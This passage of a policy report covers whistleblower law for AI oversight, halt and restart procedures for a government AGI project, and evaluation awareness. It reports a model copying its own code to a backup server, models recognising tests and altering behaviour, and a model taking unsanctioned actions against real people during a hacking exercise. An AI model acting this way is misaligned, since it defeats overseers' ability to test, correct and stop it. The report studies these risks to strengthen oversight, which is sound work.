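Both offices are therefore working better than they were in mid-2025, when the Merit Board could not decide appeals. But after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss the Special Counsel and the board's members at will. The offices may handle an ordinary dispute between a caseworker and a supervisor well, but a complaint about an AI project that the President had promised to deliver would be a harder test. Some former officials have given up on the board. Government Executive reported that Liz Oyer, the government's former pardon attorney, called it "a dead end" in September 2026 and went to court over her 2025 dismissal.

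Some civil servants can no longer use these offices. A rule of February 2026 created a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff whose work influences policy. Section 2302 excludes these positions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, so the Special Counsel cannot investigate retaliation against the people who hold them. OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, says the ban on retaliation still applies but the employing agencies will enforce it. In June, Trump moved about 8,000 civil servants into the category, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*. Their posts are senior, but there are far fewer of them than the tens of thousands Justice Gorsuch mentioned.

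Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* quotes Scott Kupor, the administration's personnel director, as insisting that "the whistleblower protections are there". POGO's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* argues that agencies cannot be trusted to police themselves and that protection without independent enforcement is symbolic. POGO has the stronger argument when a complaint concerns the agency's own leaders, because they would control the office that hears it. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

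The category could include the people who oversee government AI. The administration reads "policy-influencing" broadly enough to cover "working with proposed regulations, guidance" and other unpublished proposals. An official on a chief AI officer's staff who drafts testing rules and reviews waivers does this kind of work, while a caseworker almost certainly does not. The people best placed to notice that an agency had waived a safeguard without good reason might therefore have the weakest protection for reporting it.

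Secrecy agreements may also deter whistleblowers. Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported that the administration was considering drastically expanding non-disclosure agreements for federal employees. Such an agreement cannot lawfully override the right to report wrongdoing, but an employee who has signed one may not know that. The Democratic bill Wagner describes would let employees sue if an agency punished them for breaking one.

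### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Secrecy agreements have already silenced people in AI companies. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Sayidali and colleagues cite both episodes to argue for a federal law for the industry.

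The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true, and could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

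Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court for a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill would fill the gap that Sayidali and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's escaped agents. No law forbade the test, so it is unclear whether any current law would have stopped the company from firing an employee who warned the government beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment. Under the bill, that employee would have a strong claim. The bill would do less for someone with a vaguer fear, because it keeps the traditional danger standard instead of adopting the looser "reasonable belief" proposal.

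The bill would probably not cover government staff. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, or in an industry affecting commerce, who pays someone for work. The definition lists companies, partnerships, contractors and individuals, but no federal agencies. Courts usually assume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The bill would cover employees of a laboratory contractor or a model supplier. It protects only "lawful" acts, so the engineer with the classified model would still have to find a cleared recipient.

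If the bill passed in this form, that engineer could seek double back pay in a jury trial. A federal employee who sat in on the same tests and made the same report would depend on the Special Counsel and the Merit Board, or only on their own agency if their job were in Schedule Policy/Career. Congress could correct this by naming federal agencies in the definition.

The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that urged the Senate's health and labour committee to act on it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no action by that committee since it received the bill on 15 May 2025. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu were to lead a companion bill in the House. Lieu is also a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

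Its sponsors have since looked for faster ways to enact its protections. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protection as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. In October, House members introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That could help the employees of many model suppliers, but it would not apply to the agencies that use their models, because the commission's jurisdiction is over businesses.

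## Proposed stop arrangements for a government project to build advanced AI

The United States has no central project to build AGI, so nobody has had to halt one. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse published what is probably the most detailed plan for doing so, though the bodies that would carry it out do not exist. The plan draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and on practice in aviation, nuclear regulation and intelligence.

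### From a junior engineer to the board

Any technical worker, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected it was about to create an extreme danger. For example, the model might be trying to break out of its training environment or have become persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it. The worker would go to one designated contact, who would halt the run without needing anyone else's permission. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no dealings with the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of stopping it. This goes further than the national laboratories' stop-work rules.

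Within an hour, the worker would have to justify the pause in writing to two internal teams, one that checks whether the project follows its own safety rules and one that estimates the risk of a catastrophe. If the threat seemed credible, the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear of it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would decide whether to restart, unless someone at a lower level had already resolved the concern.

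Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A version for AI would send each warning to the President and the project's safety teams at the same time, so a supervisor could not hold it back.

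The President could also order an immediate halt alone, for instance during a diplomatic crisis over the project. To protect the model from theft, the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. This rules out a remote switch, so the President's order would go through the same designated contact as the engineer's. If the contact were ill, unreachable or unwilling, neither the President nor the engineer could stop the run through the official procedure. Having two contacts on duty, either of whom could act, would remove this reliance on one person at little expense.

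Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would need the board's permission at four checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data;
- before post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks and adds safety features;
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

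At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The team could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted to allow it. The team would bear the burden of proof for showing that the next step was safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

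Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed the rule strictly would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and thinks the project should prepare for it.

The plan is less clear about what happens if nobody makes a decision. Senior staff must approve a longer pause, which implies that training resumes if they do not. But restarting requires a safety case and a supermajority, which implies that training stays off without both. If training resumes by default, a pause could end because an official was unavailable, whereas if it stays off by default, a minority of the board could prolong the pause indefinitely.

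### An incident hour by hour

An invented incident shows where the procedure could fail. While a government project is post-training a model, an engineer on the night shift notices in a log that the model has copied some of its own training code to a backup server it had no reason to use. This could be a software bug or an early attempt by the model to preserve a copy of itself. The one-hour deadline and the delay of several hours before the board hears are from the plan, and the other times are invented.

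| Time | What happens | Who now knows | How the halt could be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The engineer sees the log entry | The engineer | The engineer assumes it is a bug and leaves it for the day shift |
| 02:10 | The engineer calls the contact, who halts the run | The contact | The contact does not answer, or asks a manager first |
| 03:00 | The engineer sends a written justification | The compliance and risk teams | The teams find the evidence too weak, and the pause lapses |
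| 07:00 | The teams judge the threat credible and alert the board | The board and a senior official | Too few members are available, or the official demands a restart |
| 11:00 | Engineers block the model's access to the backup server | The project's managers | Managers declare the problem solved, so the board never votes |
| Day 9 | The technical team presents a safety case | Everyone involved in the restart | The board approves a case that depends on unreliable tests |

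The pause is especially easy to overturn at 03:00, because the engineer has had less than an hour to write the justification and can truthfully say only that the cause is unknown. If the reviewers treat this as a weak case, training resumes when staff know least about the problem. A better rule would extend the pause until someone has explained the log entry.

By 11:00 the engineers have made it impossible for the model to repeat the copying, but they still do not know why it happened. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour, yet the plan lets staff below the board resolve a concern. Sending every pause of more than a few hours to the board would prevent managers from resolving such concerns themselves.

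The halt may also leave other copies of the model running. The engineer stopped one training run, but researchers elsewhere in the project might be using an earlier version with the same fault. To stop every copy, the contact would need an up-to-date list of the copies and who was running each one.

### Saboteurs, rivals and a captured board

A spy, or an employee who wanted the project to fail, could misuse the right to pause training. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and an internal team quickly reviews the request. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly people could lose control of a model. Some researchers think a model might improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to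 let any employee pause training at once. Requiring senior approval for a pause to last more than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

This convincingly addresses a single false alarm, but a saboteur could call another pause as soon as the first ended. The project could require a colleague's support for any pause after a person's first each month. Twenty saboteurs acting without that support could then stop training for 20 hours in a month of about 720, or less than 3 percent of the time, plus the time needed to restart. That seems a small loss in exchange for letting an engineer act immediately in a real emergency.

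A long pause is harder to defend if a rival state may be about to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, whichever country built it. The United States may also misjudge how close its rivals are. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb. The plan would therefore have a separate office track rivals, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

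If the board confirmed a serious danger, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China that it had paused, ideally show evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. China might use the pause to catch up, and the evidence might reveal how to build a similar model. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that prototype hardware for enforcing limits on AI chips would take about 18 months of concentrated work, so the United States would have to start that work well before it needed to pause.

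A President might also want to continue training after the board had refused permission. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give the board binding authority, but wrote the plan before *Trump v. Slaughter*, under which a President could probably dismiss the board's members. The uncertainty about lapsed pauses matters most here, because if pauses lapse without senior approval, dismissals could let training resume by leaving too few members to extend the pause. Dismissals would only make a restart harder if training stays off by default.

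The board could also come to share the project's goals. The plan is meant to prevent this by appointing members with expertise in catastrophic risks, for example from METR or Redwood Research, independent organisations that study the safety of advanced models. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as contractors on site. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this arrangement with the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, whose four scientific advisers were not full members and could not make binding recommendations.

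The choice of experts could largely determine how the board votes. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts were more worried. Requiring this knowledge would favour people inclined to stop the project, while choosing eminent AI researchers who lack it would favour people inclined to continue. No choice is neutral, but Congress could require some members of each kind. There would also be few independent experts to choose from, because the project might already have recruited most people who work at AI companies.

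### Models that recognise tests

The safety case depends heavily on tests, which lose much of their value if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, explains that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless during testing and behave differently in use.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it reasoned before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this in 12.7 percent of cases, or 17.1 percent when it reasoned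 first.

When asked, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because the situations seemed unusually sensitive. More realistic software cannot completely solve this problem, because testing whether a model would sabotage important safety work requires giving it such work. A government AGI project might have some advantage, because its everyday work would be just as sensitive, making tests harder to recognize. But Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

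Newer models seem harder to test. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) reported that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

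In an automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these results and objects that the company gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. A board could not tell from the 43 percent figure alone how much to discount a good result.

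Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. In a UK AISI hacking exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

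A manager who wants to restart the model despite the engineer's odd log entry could argue that it knew it was in a training exercise and would never do the same in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks the situation is simulated. A board could adopt a rule that one bad result is enough to stop a model but a set of good results is not enough to restart it.

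The nine runs also give a rough idea of how much retesting a restart would need. If a fault appears in nine of 43 runs, the chance that a single run looks clean is 34 in 43, or about 79 percent. If engineers applied a fix that did nothing, five more runs would still all look clean about 31 percent of the time (0.79⁵). Bringing that below 5 percent would take 13 clean runs, assuming that the runs are independent and the model does not recognise the retest.

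A safety case should include evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves in a planned test, such as security alerts and strict limits on what the model can access. UK AISI described a case in which it accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure, which triggered a security alert but caused no damage.

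### Other plans for a state-led project

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several rival proposals. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests an alliance of nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the alliance's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. With fewer competitors, the project could pause for months at a time. The author describes the proposal as unfinished and has since become more hesitant about it.

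The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The wording suggests that each leader could use them alone, although the draft treaty does not mention the switches. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. All other decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Restarting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States might be able to order a restart alone after another country had halted the run.

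Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* addresses a different danger, that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. A central project would increase this danger because its leaders could have powerful systems that nobody else had. They could also train these systems to be secretly loyal to them, and outsiders would lack the skills to detect it. The report recommends avoiding centralisation where possible. For any central project, it recommends that no official have too much power to decide alone, and that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project. It does not assign the power to halt the whole project to anyone in particular.

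| Plan | Who can stop the system | Who can restart it | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical worker or the President, through one contact | The board, by supermajority | Loss of control and serious misuse |
| Forethought, international project | Apparently any founding country | Unclear; perhaps the United States alone | One country controlling superintelligence |
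| Forethought, coup prevention | Not assigned to one office; several bodies oversee the project | Not specified | A small group seizing power |

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement if the first AGI project could turn into a world government. The draft treaty would therefore require a permanent settlement within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner, but it does not specify whether the project must stop if members cannot agree on one. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists how to end or leave a national project among its topics.

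### The power to stop and the power to keep running

Making a powerful AI system easy to stop and hard to keep running usually spreads power more widely. Someone who can keep the system running despite everyone else's objections can use it for whatever it is able to do, including surveillance, hacking or commanding weapons, while someone who can only stop it can take those abilities away from others but cannot use them.

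But once other people depend on a system, the threat to switch it off can be used to coerce them. Under the international plan, a small founding country could threaten to halt the whole project unless it received a larger share of the profits. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches and mentions a variant in which each country could destroy only its own chips. If the other eight countries owned half the chips in equal shares, each could destroy about 6 percent of the total. That would be enough to make a serious protest but not enough to force the project to meet its demands.

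A leader could also gain power by stopping a system selectively. A President might cite a safety fault to halt the copies that auditors and members of Congress use, while keeping the White House's copies running. To prevent this, a stop order should cover every copy with the same fault, including those used by the person who gave the order.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that people be able to switch off autonomous weapons remotely, through a mechanism that does not depend on the AI behaving correctly. If one commander held the switch for every weapon, that commander could disable the forces most likely to resist a coup. Giving each officer a switch only for the weapons under their own command would reduce this risk, but shutting down all the weapons would take longer.

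### One person to stop, several to restart

A rule that lets one person stop a training run but requires several to restart it makes sense because an unnecessary pause wastes time and money, while an unsafe restart could do irreversible harm. Requiring more votes to restart makes an unsafe restart less likely but can prolong an unnecessary pause.

Suppose each of five board members has a 20 percent chance of approving a faulty system and an 80 percent chance of approving a safe one. If three votes are enough, the board restarts a faulty system about 6 percent of the time. Requiring four votes cuts that to less than 1 percent but raises the chance that a safe system fails its first vote from about 6 to 26 percent.

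These figures assume that the members judge independently. If all five rely on the same safety case, and the model detected the tests behind it, they will probably all be wrong. The chance of restarting a faulty system would then be closer to 20 percent, whether the rule required three votes or four. Giving members different evidence, such as results from their own tests or the security logs, could protect the public more than requiring another vote.

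The rule works less well for a system that people already rely on, such as one that runs benefit payments or air defence. One person could be allowed to switch such a system to an earlier version or to manual work, provided that a second person outside the operator confirms the change within a day. This requirement would make it harder for one official to use the threat of a shutdown as leverage.

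Cryptography could help enforce a rule on restarts. The international plan would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a part, possibly using a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. This method can split the key to the weights into shares and set how many are needed to rebuild it. It encodes the key as one point on a curve and gives each holder a different point. Enough points determine the curve and reveal the key, but with even one too few, every possible key remains equally likely. With nine holders and a threshold of six, any six could restart a halted model, and any four could prevent a restart by withholding their shares. Forethought does not propose a specific threshold.

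The shares cannot stop a model that is already running, because the machines running it hold the decrypted weights. The project would therefore still need a physical switch. Anyone who copied the weights during operation could also restart the model elsewhere without the other holders. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several safe places. Before a restart, the holders could use the fingerprint to confirm that the weights were the ones they approved, but it would not reveal a stolen copy.

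The method also depends on who holds the shares. Nine governments can refuse independently. If nine American officials held the shares instead, and the President could dismiss and replace all nine, the President could eventually collect enough shares to restart the model. Giving some to officials of Congress would make that harder, but the Supreme Court might treat a restart as an executive decision in which Congress is not allowed to take part.
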